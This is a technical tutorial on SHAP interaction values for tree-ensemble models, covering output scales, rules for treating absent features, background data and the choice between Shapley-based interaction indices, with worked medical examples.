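VanderWeele and Knol recommend reporting interactions on both the additive and multiplicative scales in most settings, but researchers seldom do. Their tutorial cites a review of 75 studies from leading epidemiology journals, in which 61% assessed interaction or effect modification but only one study reported an additive measure. VanderWeele and Knol attribute this to convenience, since standard logistic regression software produces the multiplicative measure automatically.

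### What the software explains by default

SHAP's tree explainer also uses the model's "raw" output by default. This output is in log-odds for binary classifiers from the boosting libraries XGBoost and LightGBM, but it is a probability for random forest classifiers from scikit-learn, a general machine-learning library. An analyst who explains a boosted model and a forest with the default settings therefore gets matrices in different units.

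The explainer also has a "probability" setting, which works only with the interventional treatment of absent features, covered in the next section. The documentation describes this setting only for SHAP values, so it is unclear whether it also works for interaction values. Neither SHAP's *Release notes* (2026), which run to version 0.52.0 in May, nor the notes for the 0.53 release candidate list probability-scale interactions for trees. Users can check the scale by adding the average output to the sum of the matrix. For the patient with a risk of 8.33%, the total is 0.083 if the scale is probability and −2.40 if it is log-odds.

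The current tree explainer in shapiq has no setting for the output scale. It passes the trees' scores to the algorithm without converting them to probabilities, so for a boosted classifier the interactions are in log-odds. In 2024, the explainer had an argument called "output_type". The current version ignores any additional named arguments, so an old script that uses this argument to get probabilities may run without an error and return log-odds.

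Fast algorithms for trees require an output that is a sum over the trees, and a boosted model's probability is not such a sum. In the tripled-odds model, converting each factor's score of 1.10 to a probability separately gives 75%. Adding two of these gives 150%, but a probability can't exceed 100%.

Rescaling the finished values does not solve the problem either. The *interpret_community.shap.tree_explainer module* in interpret-community, which builds on SHAP, has a setting that approximately scales log-odds values to probabilities. Multiplying a whole interaction matrix by one factor would correct its total, but any entry that was zero would stay zero. For the patient with both factors and a starting risk of 1%, this would give two main effects of 2.26 points each and no interaction, whereas the exact main effects are 1.83 points each and the exact interaction is 0.86 points.

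An analyst can get exact interactions on the probability scale by converting each prediction to a probability before averaging to obtain v(S), then applying the interaction formula. Evaluating every feature set takes four expected outputs for two features and over a million for 20.

### Reports that leave out the scale

A reader cannot tell how large an interaction is without knowing its scale. On the probability scale, an interaction of 0.2 adds 20 percentage points to the prediction. On the log-odds scale, it multiplies the odds by 1.22, which raises a risk of 1% by about 0.2 percentage points and a risk of 50% by about 5 percentage points.

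A reported interaction of zero can be more misleading, because a reader may take it to mean that one factor makes no difference to the harm done by the other. VanderWeele and Knol give the example of factor V Leiden, a mutation that raises the risk of blood clots in the veins about sevenfold. Oral contraceptives multiply the risk of clots by a similar ratio in carriers and non-carriers, so the multiplicative interaction is close to zero. But because carriers start with about seven times the risk, the contraceptives add about seven times as much absolute risk for them, which makes carrier status relevant to a woman's decision to take them.

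For studies that follow a group of people over time, VanderWeele and Knol suggest reporting the actual risk for each combination of exposures. A report on a tree model can do the same for the two features it discusses. Suppose the risk is 1% with neither factor, 2.94% with either one alone and 8.33% with both. A reader can work out that the second factor triples the odds whether or not the patient has the first, and that it adds 1.94 percentage points to the risk without the first factor and 5.39 points with it.

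## Choosing what it means for a feature to be absent

A model needs a value for every feature, so to find the expected output when a patient's cough is unknown, the analyst has to substitute a value for it. Most of the examples so far treated the features as independent, in which case the usual rules for choosing that value give the same expected output. Medical features are often correlated, as age and blood pressure are. The rules then give different expected outputs, and two of them can produce a pair interaction in a model that only adds its features together.

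### Three rules for unknown features

The interventional rule, which many papers call the marginal rule, uses a background dataset of other patients. To compute v(S), the analyst copies the patient's values for the features in S into every background row, leaves the other values unchanged, runs the model on the resulting rows and averages the outputs. This breaks any link between the known and unknown features but keeps the links among the unknown ones.

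Under the conditional rule, also called the observational rule, the unknown features take values that are likely given the known ones. If only the fever is known, the analyst averages the predictions for patients who have a fever. With many features, there may be no other patient who shares all the known values, so the analyst needs a second model to estimate how the features vary together. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) points out that an exact calculation requires a separate distribution for every set of features, or over a million distributions for 20 features.

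The path-dependent rule needs only the trees and the number of training samples that took each branch. The calculation starts at the top of each tree and follows the patient's branch at every test on a known feature. At a test on an unknown feature, it follows both branches and weights each by its share of the training samples that reached the test. The value v(S) is the weighted average of the leaf values it reaches, summed over the trees. According to *Quadrature-TreeSHAP*, this rule is the most widely used variant because it is efficient.

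The path-dependent rule was meant to estimate conditional values from the tree alone. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues, 2023) shows that in general the rule matches neither the conditional nor the interventional rule, however large the training set.

### A false interaction in A + B

Suppose a model predicts A + B, where A and B are the results of two tests for the same condition, with 1 for positive and 0 for negative. Each test is positive in half of all patients, and the two tests agree in 90% of all patients. So 45% of patients are positive on both, 45% are negative on both, 5% are positive only on A, and 5% are positive only on B. The average prediction is 1, and the prediction for a patient who is positive on both is 2.

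When only A is known for this patient, the three rules give these expected outputs:

- Interventional: B keeps its overall average of 0.5, so v = 1.5.
- Conditional: 90% of patients with a positive A also have a positive B, so v = 1.9.
- Path-dependent, with one tree that tests A and then B: the patient goes down the positive branch for A, where 90% of the training samples had a positive B, so v = 1.9.

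The first two rules treat B the same way as A, but the path-dependent rule does not. When only B is known, the calculation follows both branches of the test on A, each with weight 1/2. It reaches leaves with values 2 and 1, so v = 1.5.

| Rule | v with A known | v with B known | SHAP value of A | SHAP value of B | Pair interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
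| Conditional | 1.9 | 1.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.8 |
| Path-dependent, one tree, A first | 1.9 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 | −0.4 |
| Path-dependent, one tree, B first | 1.5 | 1.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 | −0.4 |
| Path-dependent, two trees with one test each | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

In the model, a positive A adds exactly 1 whatever B is, so A and B do not interact. The conditional interaction of −0.8 comes from the correlation between the two tests among the patients. Learning that A is positive raises the expected output by 0.9 if B is unknown, because a positive A makes a positive B likely, but by only 0.1 if B is already known. The difference, −0.8, measures how much the information from the two tests overlaps.

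The models in the last three rows are the same function of A and B, so they give every patient the same prediction. They differ only in how their tests are arranged, but this changes both the SHAP values and the interaction. Filom and colleagues give an example in which a training algorithm could easily produce either of two such trees, because its usual criteria rate their first splits almost equally. By their figures, for 27% of the data, the two features have SHAP values of −0.49 and −0.25 in one tree and −0.29 and −0.45 in the other, so the more important feature changes. *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (2024) gives an example in which a feature's attribution changes sign between two trees with identical predictions.

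Interventional values can't change in this way, because they depend only on the model's outputs. They also give an interaction of exactly zero whenever no part of the model combines the two features. For each background row, the second difference compares four model outputs, and if the two features contribute separately, their contributions cancel.

The log-odds check on boosted models with one test per tree therefore works under the interventional and path-dependent rules. Under the conditional rule, a non-zero interaction in such a model may reflect only correlation between features.

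### How large the false interaction is

For continuous features, the simplest case is the model x₁ + x₂, where both features follow a standard normal distribution (average 0, standard deviation 1) and have correlation ρ. If x₁ is known, the expected value of x₂ is ρx₁. The conditional expected outputs are therefore:

- 0 with nothing known;
- x₁ + ρx₁ with only the first feature known;
- x₂ + ρx₂ with only the second known;
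- x₁ + x₂ with both known.

The second difference is −ρ(x₁ + x₂). With a correlation of 0.5, a patient who is one standard deviation above average on both features has a prediction of 2, two main effects of 1.5 and an interaction of −1. A patient equally far below average on both has an interaction of +1. If one feature is as far above average as the other is below, the interaction is 0. For A + B, where the correlation is 0.8 and the patient is 0.5 above average on each test, the same formula gives −0.8 × (0.5 + 0.5) = −0.8.

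In *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, Rozenfeld (2024) derives the conditional SHAP values for a weighted sum, b₁x₁ + b₂x₂. The pair interaction is −ρ(b₂x₁ + b₁x₂). If b₁ is 0, the model does not use the first feature, but that feature still has a conditional SHAP value of ρb₂x₁/2 and an interaction of −ρb₂x₁ with the second.

Correlation can also hide an interaction that is in the model. Suppose each symptom in the fever-and-cough example still occurs in half of the patients, but 90% of patients now have both symptoms or neither. The average prediction rises from 20 to 36. The explanation for a patient with both symptoms depends heavily on the rule for absent features.

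| Rule | Main effect of fever | Main effect of cough | Pair interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 4 | 4 | 36 |
| Path-dependent, fever tested first | 36 | 4 | 4 |
| Conditional | 36 | 36 | −28 |

Each row adds up to 44, the prediction of 80 minus the average of 36. In the model, neither symptom raises the risk without the other, which is about as strong an interaction as a model can have. But the conditional interaction is negative, because a patient with one symptom nearly always has the other, so the second symptom adds little information. The reversal also appears in a simulated two-feature example in *InstaSHAP* (2025). There, increasing the correlation between the features weakened the interaction term until, on its own, it was negatively correlated with the function it was supposed to help explain.

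### The case for interventional values

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defend the interventional rule with a causal argument. They distinguish a patient's real characteristics from the numbers entered into the model. A patient's fever and cough may have a common cause, but anyone can change one entry in the computer without changing the others, and the model's output depends only on the entries. The analyst should therefore measure the effect of one entry by setting it to the patient's value and leaving the other entries at their usual distribution.

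The main example is a model that outputs x₁, with a second feature x₂ that always equals x₁ in the data. Both features are 1 half the time and 0 otherwise. For a person with x₁ = x₂ = 1, the conditional rule gives each feature a SHAP value of 0.25, although the model never uses x₂. The pair interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0.5 = −0.5. Under the interventional rule, x₂ gets a SHAP value of 0 and the interaction is also 0.

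Lundberg and Lee originally defined SHAP with conditional expectations and approximated these with interventional averages, assuming that the features were independent. Janzing and colleagues consider the approximation the right definition, so they see later efforts to estimate the conditional values more accurately as misguided.

Rozenfeld goes further and calls the conditional approach fundamentally flawed. He shows that, with two features, the conditional SHAP values are the average of two causal accounts. In the first, A influences B, so A gets credit for its own effect and for what it implies about B. In the second, B influences A. For the patient with two positive tests, A gets 0.9 in the first account and 0.1 in the second, which average to 0.5. Rozenfeld concludes that the conditional rule treats correlation as causation. This objection is strong if a reader takes the values as effects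 of changing a feature, but weaker if the reader takes them as measures of information, since a positive A does make a positive B more likely.

### Patients who could not exist

Defenders of the conditional rule object that interventional values depend on predictions for impossible people. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) gives an example from census data, where a hybrid person may be listed as both "never married" and "husband". Rozenfeld, who favours the interventional rule, gives the example of someone under 16 with a driver's licence. Kumar and colleagues consider a feature calculated from two others. Body mass index (BMI), for example, is calculated from height and weight. If the analyst keeps a patient's height and weight but takes the BMI from a background row, the three values are inconsistent in almost every hybrid.

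Training gives a model little or no information about such cases, so its predictions for them may be arbitrary. In the A + B example, when A is known and positive, half of the hybrid patients have a positive A and a negative B, but only 5% of real patients do. Suppose the model has too few of these patients to learn from and predicts 2 for them instead of 1. The interventional interaction for a patient with two positive tests then changes from 0 to −0.45, while the conditional interaction only changes from −0.8 to −0.85. The −0.45 is faithful to the model, which now does combine the two tests. But it comes from an error on 5% of patients, and it appears in the explanations of the 45% who have two positive tests.

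Someone can also exploit this weakness deliberately. Kumar and colleagues describe how Slack and others built models that discriminate illegally in real cases but behave differently on the unrealistic cases that an interventional explainer generates. The explanations then make these models look fair. This is a serious problem for an auditor who cannot trust the model's developer.

For similar reasons, *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020) argues for conditional values and offers two ways to estimate them, either by learning to fill in missing features realistically or by learning the value function directly. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) proposes a compromise in which the analyst still sets features independently of the others but averages only over hybrids within a plausible region, which a separate classifier can identify. Rozenfeld responds to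 the objection by arguing that unrealistic hybrids are a practical problem, caused by sparse data and poor extrapolation, and that analysts can often fix at least part of it.

Conditional values also depend on which features the analyst chooses to include. Kumar and colleagues show this by adding a feature C that duplicates B, as when a dataset records one measurement in two units. The model's predictions for real patients stay the same, but in the A + B example the conditional SHAP value of A falls from 0.5 to 0.37, and its interaction with B shrinks from −0.8 to −0.4. Kumar and colleagues call the choice between the two rules a "catch-22".

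### Explaining a model and describing data

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that neither rule is right in general, because the interventional rule shows how the model uses its inputs, while the conditional rule shows what the features reveal about the prediction, given how they occur together in the data.

Chen and colleagues demonstrate the difference with survey data on 25,535 people. Their linear model predicts death within five years from age, income, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference, but doesn't use BMI. Interventional SHAP values therefore give BMI no credit. Conditional values give it credit if the analyst includes it, because it is correlated with features that the model uses. That would mislead someone who wants to know what the model does with BMI, but could help someone checking whether a model relies indirectly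 on a characteristic that its developers left out, such as race. Chen and colleagues note that a plain correlation analysis can also detect this indirect reliance.

Two of their experiments compare the rules on practical tasks. In the first, they trained a logistic regression to predict whether borrowers would default. For each applicant, they ranked the features by SHAP value and set the top ones to their averages one at a time. The predicted log-odds of default fell much faster with the interventional ranking. This follows from the definitions, because in a linear model a feature's interventional SHAP value is its coefficient times its distance from the average, which is exactly the change the experiment measured. The result confirms that interventional values suit an applicant who wants to change the model's output, but it is not independent evidence for them.

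The second experiment used gene activity data from patients with leukaemia. Chen and colleagues simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes and fitted a lasso regression, which tends to use a few features from each correlated group and leave out the rest. Ranking genes by conditional values recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by interventional values, because conditional values gave credit to relevant genes that the regression had left out. Interventional values also recovered more of the 40 when the researchers replaced the lasso with an elastic net, a regression that spreads its coefficients over correlated features. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while preparing the conditional calculation took six hours, so changing the model may be easier than changing the explanation method when the question is about biology.

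*Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (Michiels, De Vos and Suykens, 2023) compares two uses of a model that ignores its second feature. In a court, the model predicts reoffending from a person's criminal record, and the second feature is race. The explanation should give race no credit, since the model does not use it. In a hospital, the model predicts a heart attack from a high heart rate, and the second feature is obesity. Michiels and colleagues argue that obesity should get some credit, because losing weight could lower the patient's heart rate. That argument requires obesity to cause the high heart rate, but the conditional rule would give obesity the same credit if the two were only correlated. They acknowledge that using causal relations would be preferable, but that these are often unknown.

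Their solution divides each conditional SHAP value into a direct part and a part that comes through other features. For the patient with two positive tests, A's 0.5 is 0.3 direct and 0.2 through B. This doesn't remove the false interaction. The direct part of A's contribution is 0.5 if A comes first and 0.1 if it comes second, so half of the −0.8 remains in the direct part.

### A test with correlated features

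Chen and colleagues experimented with SHAP values in linear models. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (Oh, 2026) examines how the choice affects the search for interactions. One of Oh's simulations used the formula x₁ + x₂ + 5x₃x₄, in which only x₃ and x₄ interact, and gave x₁ and x₃ a correlation of 0.8. Oh trained models on 3,000 noisy cases and measured how often the pair with the highest interaction score was the pair that truly interacts.

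With conditional sampling, this happened in 79% of cases for a random forest and 84% for XGBoost. Oh reports that interventional sampling recovered the true pair more accurately. Interventional sampling averaged 89% and 91% over seven simulations, but some of those had no correlated features, so the averages do not show how much conditional sampling lowered the score in this simulation.

The result supports using interventional values to find interactions in a model, but the test was narrow. Oh approximated the conditional rule by sampling from the training cases nearest to the patient, and a better approximation might do better. Oh also devised the interaction score, which replaces two features while keeping all others at the patient's values, instead of averaging over every set of known features. When Oh applied the conditional method to the true formula instead of a fitted model, it found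 the right pair every time. The failures therefore came from combining conditional sampling with the small errors of fitted models.

On real data, the choice of sampling changed how Oh's method ranked the features, most of all for strongly correlated ones such as latitude and longitude. Oh uses interventional sampling by default and recommends reporting results from both kinds of sampling when features are strongly correlated.

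The interventional rule is better for auditing a model, because an auditor wants to know whether the model combines two features, and only this rule guarantees an interaction of zero when it does not. The auditor should also check how common the hybrid patients are in real data, since an interaction may depend on predictions for very rare kinds of patient. The conditional rule is more suitable for describing data, provided readers understand that a negative interaction may be a sign of overlapping information. Path-dependent values are convenient for a first look. If they show an interaction between two correlated features, recalculating it with the interventional rule will show whether it remains, and in the A + B example it changes from −0.4 to 0.

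### Choosing the background group

An analyst who uses the interventional rule must also choose the background patients. *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (Laberge and Pequignot, 2022) starts with a background of one person. The SHAP values then divide the difference between two people's predictions among the features, which explains, for example, why the model gives person A a higher risk of stroke than person B. With a larger background, the values are averages of these one-to-one comparisons.

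For the original fever-and-cough tree, where the symptoms are independent, the explanation depends heavily on the comparison used. The table shows this for a patient with both symptoms, whose prediction is 80.

| Background patient | Main effect of fever | Main effect of cough | Pair interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| fever and cough | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| fever, no cough | 0 | 80 | 0 |
| cough, no fever | 80 | 0 | 0 |
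| neither | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| Average of the four | 20 | 20 | 20 |

The average matches the earlier result, but no single comparison does. If the background contains only healthy people, the whole explanation is an interaction of 80. If the background comes from a ward where everyone has a fever and nobody has a cough, the explanation is a main effect of 80 for the cough, with no interaction.

The analyst should therefore choose a background that matches the question. To explain why a patient's risk differs from that of a hospital's usual patients, the analyst should sample the background at random from those patients, even if the model's training data came from elsewhere. The path-dependent rule does not allow this choice, because its weights always come from the training samples.

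An explanation of why a 70-year-old's risk is high for that age should use a background containing only people of about 70. Age then gets almost no credit and its interactions nearly disappear, because the patient and the background hardly differ in age. Blood pressure's main effect becomes its effect at age 70. The narrower background also produces fewer unrealistic combinations of age and other features.

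Whichever group is chosen, an analyst comparing patients should use the same background for all of them. Otherwise, a difference between two explanations may come from the background instead of the patients.

The sample also has to be large enough. Filom and colleagues cite the SHAP documentation's recommendation of 100 to 1,000 rows, and note that computing time grows in proportion to the number of rows. In the fever-and-cough tree, the interaction for a patient with both symptoms is 80 times the share of background patients who have neither. The true value is 20. With 100 random rows, the standard error is about 3.5 points, and with 1,000 it is about 1.1. An analyst can measure this error by repeating the calculation with a new random sample from the same group.

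Sarpong and Commey recommend that studies report the value function and the reference data along with the attributions. For interaction terms, this means stating the rule for absent features, who the background patients were, how many there were and how the analyst selected them.

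## Choosing an index when three or more features interact

The matrix of main effects and pairwise interactions has no cell for an effect that requires three features at once. Its cells must still add up to the prediction minus the average, so a three-way effect has to go into the main effects and the pairs. Interaction indices divide it differently, and they can give the same term opposite signs for the same patient and model.

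Three-way effects arise easily in tree ensembles because a leaf can depend on every feature tested along its path. Yang, Sudjianto and colleagues (2024) point out in *Inherently Interpretable Tree Ensemble Learning* that tree depth limits how many features can interact. Trees with two tests per path can combine at most two features, but deeper trees can combine three or more.

### Where a three-way effect goes

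Suppose a model adds 1 point to a risk score if a patient has a fever, a cough and a rash, and nothing otherwise. We are explaining the prediction for a patient with all three symptoms, and the background consists of people with none. Under the interventional rule, v is 1 when all three symptoms are known and 0 for every smaller set.

For the fever and the cough, the second difference is 0 if the rash is unknown and 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 if it is known. The standard index weights each case by 1/2, so the pair interaction is 1/2. The other two pairs get the same value. Each symptom has a SHAP value of 1/3, and its main effect is that value minus half of each of its two pair interactions, or 1/3 − 1/4 − 1/4 = −1/6.

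The total is correct, since three pair interactions of 1/2 and three main effects of −1/6 add up to 1. But a main effect of −1/6 suggests that the fever by itself lowers the score, and a fever never lowers the score in this model. The pair interaction of 1/2 still has its usual meaning, as an average of 0 and 1. The main effect is only a remainder, so it offsets whatever the pairs over-count.

The size of this leak follows from splitting the value function into pure effects. The pure effect of a group of features is the part of the expected output that appears only when the whole group is known. For one feature it is v(i) − v(∅), and for two it is the second difference with nothing else known. For three it is

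v(ijk) − v(ij) − v(ik) − v(jk) + v(i) + v(j) + v(k) − v(∅).

Game theorists call these pure effects Harsanyi dividends or the Möbius transform. For any set S, v(S) equals v(∅) plus the pure effects of all the groups inside S.

A pure effect of size m among k features, where k is at least 2, contributes two amounts to the standard matrix:

- It adds m/k to each feature's SHAP value. The feature that completes the group receives all of m, and each of the k features is equally likely to come last.
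- It adds m/(k − 1) to the interaction of each pair. The second difference equals m only when the other k − 2 features are already known. If the pair counts as one item, it comes last among k − 1 items with probability 1/(k − 1).

Each feature belongs to k − 1 of these pairs, and half the sum of their interactions is m/2. The main effect therefore receives m/k − m/2 = m(1/k − 1/2). This is 0 for two features, −m/6 for three and −m/4 for four. With ten features, each main effect receives −0.4m. The ten main effects total −4m and the 45 pairs total +5m, although the effect they explain has size m.

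The leak is smaller with a more varied background. If half of the background patients have each symptom, independently of the others, the average score is 1/8, and every pure effect is also 1/8 for a patient with all three symptoms. The fever's main effect in the standard matrix is 1/8 − 1/48, or 0.104 instead of 0.125. For a patient with a fever and a cough but no rash, the three-way effect is −1/8, so the fever's main effect is 0.146. The fever's main effect therefore depends on whether the patient has a rash, which could not happen when only pairs interacted.

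### Keeping larger effects out of the main effects

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, proposed an index that prevents this leak. The analyst first chooses an order, which is the size of the largest group that gets its own term. At order two, a feature's main effect is simply its pure effect, v(i) − v(∅). For each pair, the analyst puts all the features in a random order, computes the second difference with the features that precede both members known, and averages over all orderings. With M features, the result is

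(2/M) Σ_S [v(S+ij) − v(S+i) − v(S+j) + v(S)] / C(M − 1, |S|),

where C(M − 1, |S|) is the number of ways to choose |S| items from M − 1. For the fever and the cough, the second difference is 1 only when the rash precedes both, which happens in a third of the orderings. Each pair therefore gets 1/3 and each main effect is 0.

The Shapley–Taylor index keeps linearity, symmetry and the dummy condition but not recursion, so a pair term is no longer the change in one feature's SHAP value when the other becomes known. It does satisfy efficiency directly, as well as interaction distribution, which means that a pure effect among many features contributes only to terms of the highest order.

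Dhamdhere and colleagues compare the indices on a model in which each of three features adds 1 point and all three together add another c points. Shapley–Taylor gives main effects of 1 and pair interactions of c/3. The standard matrix gives main effects of 1 − c/6 and pair interactions of c/2. (The paper prints the main effects as 1 − c/3, but its definition gives 1 − c/6.) If c is 12, each main effect in the standard matrix is −1, although each feature on its own raises the output by 1.

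A rule that requires any two of three criteria causes a different problem. Suppose a patient meets all three and the background patients meet none. If the third criterion is unknown, the other two raise the output from 0 to 1 only together, so their second difference is 1. If the third is known, either of the other two is enough, and the second difference is −1. The standard pair interaction averages these to 0, leaving three main effects of 1/3, the same explanation as for a model that adds 1/3 for each criterion. The Shapley–Taylor index weights the first case by 2/3 and the second by 1/3, so each pair gets 1/3 and the main effects are 0.

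Tsai and colleagues object that Shapley–Taylor main effects use almost none of the value function. In their example, 11 people work on a task that needs at least two of them. A group of two or more earns 1 unit per person, minus 0.1 for every pair in it, because some pairs work badly together. A reasonable summary would credit each person with about 1 and each pair with about −0.1.

| Index at order two | Each person | Each pair |
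|---|---|---|
| Standard matrix | 0.5 | 0 |
| Shapley–Taylor | 0 | 0.1 |
| Faith-Shap | 0.95 | −0.091 |

A person alone earns nothing, so the Shapley–Taylor main effects are 0. The 55 pair terms must then add up to the whole group's earnings of 5.5, so each is positive even though every pair reduces the total. If the loss per pair rises to 0.2, the whole group earns nothing and every Shapley–Taylor term is 0, although every group of two to ten people still earns something.

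### Fitting the value function

Faith-Shap, the index that Tsai and colleagues propose, treats the explanation as an approximation. An order-two explanation predicts the expected output for any set of known features, by adding the main effects and pair terms inside that set to v(∅). Faith-Shap chooses the terms that make these predictions as accurate as possible. It minimises

Σ_S w(S) × [v(S) − v(∅) − (main effects and pair terms inside S)]²,

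with w(S) = (M − 1) / [C(M, |S|) × |S| × (M − |S|)].

The sum covers every set except the empty one and the full one, and the fit must be exact when all features are known. With these weights and no pair terms, the best fit gives the ordinary SHAP values. Faith-Shap keeps this best-fit property when it adds pairs, and it also satisfies linearity, symmetry, the dummy condition and efficiency. Like Shapley–Taylor, it does not satisfy recursion.

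In the three-symptom example, all the weights are equal, and by symmetry every symptom has the same main effect a and every pair has the same interaction term b. The exact-fit condition is 3a + 3b = 1, so b = 1/3 − a. The true value is 0 for one or two symptoms. The fit predicts a for one symptom and 2a + b = a + 1/3 for two, so the sum of squared errors is smallest at a = −1/6, which gives b = 1/2.

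These numbers are the same as in the standard matrix, but here they are the solution to the fitting problem. They give predictions of −1/6 for each single symptom and 1/6 for each pair, so all six predictions are off by 1/6. The Shapley–Taylor terms give exact predictions for single symptoms but are off by 1/3 for each pair, so their total squared error is twice as large. The negative main effect is therefore a compromise in the fit and still does not mean that a fever lowers the score.

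The next table shows how each index divides a pure effect of 1 among the features that produce it.

| Index at order two | Three features: main effect | Three features: pair term | Four features: main effect | Four features: pair term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard matrix | −1/6 | 1/2 | −1/4 | 1/3 |
| Shapley–Taylor | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/6 |
| Faith-Shap | −1/6 | 1/2 | −1/5 | 3/10 |

Because all three indices are linear, a full explanation is the sum of such contributions, so Faith-Shap and the standard matrix can differ only when four or more features interact. In every row, a feature's main effect plus half the sum of its pair terms equals its SHAP value, which is 1/3 for three features and 1/4 for four. *PolySHAP* (2026) proves a related result, that a fit limited to a given order keeps the model's Shapley values. You therefore can't tell from the row totals which index produced a matrix.

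The example with 11 people favours Faith-Shap because the earnings are exactly a sum of individual and pair terms except when someone works alone, and that exception can have little effect on a least-squares fit. Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024), in *KernelSHAP-IQ*, proved that the standard pair interactions also solve a weighted least-squares problem, in which they approximate what the SHAP values leave unexplained. That problem puts very heavy weight on sets with just one feature known or just one unknown. The choice between the two indices therefore depends partly on which sets the explanation should fit best.

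The same paper points out that Faith-Shap's solution depends on the maximum interaction order, which is a practical drawback. An analyst who moves from pairs to triples has to solve a new fitting problem, and the new terms are related to the old ones in a complicated way. The standard index of a pair, however, is the same average second difference at any order, and a simple correction turns it into the terms of a higher-order explanation.

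### Adding terms for larger groups

That correction defines the n-Shapley values, or k-SII, of *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, by Sebastian Bordt and Ulrike von Luxburg. It gives the SHAP values at order one and the standard matrix at order two. Moving to order three makes three changes for each triple:

- it adds a term for the triple, equal to its Shapley interaction index;
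- it subtracts half of that term from each of the three pairs inside the triple;
- it adds a sixth of that term to each of the three features.

The factors −1/2 and 1/6 are Bernoulli numbers, which also supply the factors for higher orders. Only these factors keep the total equal to the prediction minus the average. For the three symptoms, the triple's term is 1, each pair becomes 1/2 − 1/2 = 0, and each main effect becomes −1/6 + 1/6 = 0, so the triple now gets the whole point.

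Bordt and von Luxburg use these values to connect explanations with generalized additive models, which are sums of functions that each depend on only a few features. In a model of order one, each function depends on a single feature, so an analyst can draw it as a curve. A model of order two also has functions of pairs of features. Statisticians often fit these models because they are easy to inspect.

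If a model has this form with at most n features per function, the n-Shapley values of order n, the Shapley–Taylor index and the Faith-Shap index all give the same terms, which are the values of the model's functions for the patient. The theorem requires either interventional values or conditional values with independent features. When conditional values are used with correlated features, the correlation can create higher-order effects that the model does not contain, just as it created a pair interaction in A + B.

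*Explanation of Machine Learning Models of Colon Cancer Using SHAP* (2022) prefers the Shapley–Taylor index to SHAP interaction values, arguing that SHAP interaction values cannot cleanly separate a function made of one main effect and two pair terms. This argument appears mistaken, because no three features interact in such a function, and the two indices therefore agree on it once the two halves of each SHAP interaction value are added together. The choice of index matters only if the cancer model itself contains interactions among three or more features.

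For any model, n-Shapley values of the highest possible order equal the pure effects. The explanation is then complete, but with 20 features it has over a million terms. Even an order-three explanation has 1,350 terms, compared with 210 at order two.

Terms for large groups of features are also harder to estimate. Bordt and von Luxburg tested this on checkerboard functions, whose output depends on several features jointly but not on any smaller group of them. When they estimated the expected outputs from too few samples, the explanations contained lower-order effects that did not exist. These effects disappeared with enough samples for a three-way function. For a seven-way function, the researchers could reliably detect the interaction, but estimating it precisely would have taken prohibitively many samples.

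### Splitting the model into functions

Statisticians have a separate tool for the same task, the functional ANOVA, which goes back to work by Wassily Hoeffding in 1948. It divides the model itself, and not just one prediction, into a constant, a function of each feature, a function of each pair and so on:

f(x) = f_∅ + Σ f_i(x_i) + Σ f_ij(x_i, x_j) + …

Each function is the expected output given the features in its group, minus the constant and the functions of all smaller groups within that group. *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2024) shows that the value of each function for a given patient is the pure effect of that group. The rule for absent features determines which version of the functional ANOVA is used.

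Yang and colleagues compute this division directly from the trees. They first assign each leaf to the group of features that its path tests. A leaf that depends on two features can also contain their main effects, so the algorithm then repeatedly subtracts averages from the larger group and adds them to the smaller ones.

The original fever-and-cough tree, for example, outputs 80 for patients with both symptoms and 0 for everyone else, and all four combinations are equally common. Averaging over fever gives 40 for a cough and 0 for no cough. Subtracting these averages leaves 40 for patients with both symptoms, −40 for those with only a cough, and 0 for the rest. Averaging those values over cough gives 20 for a fever and −20 for no fever. Subtracting again leaves 20 for patients with both symptoms or neither and −20 for patients with one. Centring the cough's values of 40 and 0 gives main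 effects of 20 and −20 and a constant of 20, as in the standard matrix.

The two methods give different results when three features interact. A functional ANOVA main effect depends only on the feature's own value, so the main effect of fever is the same for every patient who has one. If the features are independent, the functions are also uncorrelated, and their variances add up to the variance of the predictions. But main effects and pair terms no longer fully explain the prediction. For the patient with three symptoms and a symptom-free background, they are all 0, and a three-way term accounts for the full 1 point. An analyst who wants to stop at pairs can report the remainder on one line, labelled as the combined effect of groups of three or more features.

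Pure effects are also limited, because they describe what a feature does when almost nothing else about the patient is known. Fumagalli and colleagues, in their paper on functional ANOVA and game theory, contrast them with full effects, which measure what a feature or pair adds when everything else is known. SHAP values and the standard pair interactions lie between the two. For fever and cough in the three-symptom example, the pure effect is 0, the standard interaction is 1/2 and the full effect is 1.

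The difference can be large in real models. In an XGBoost model of California house prices, the researchers measured how much each feature contributed to the variation in predictions. Median income had almost no pure effect but a strong full effect, mostly through higher-order interactions involving latitude and longitude. An analyst who looked only at pure main effects would have missed most of its influence.

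### Choosing the order and the index

The choice of order comes before the choice of index, because the indices agree whenever the order is high enough. If no path in any tree tests more than two different features, order two is sufficient under the interventional and path-dependent rules. The analyst can check this from the trees without calculating any interactions. The check applies only to the scale on which the tree outputs are added, since converting log-odds to probabilities can create three-way interactions as well as pairwise ones.

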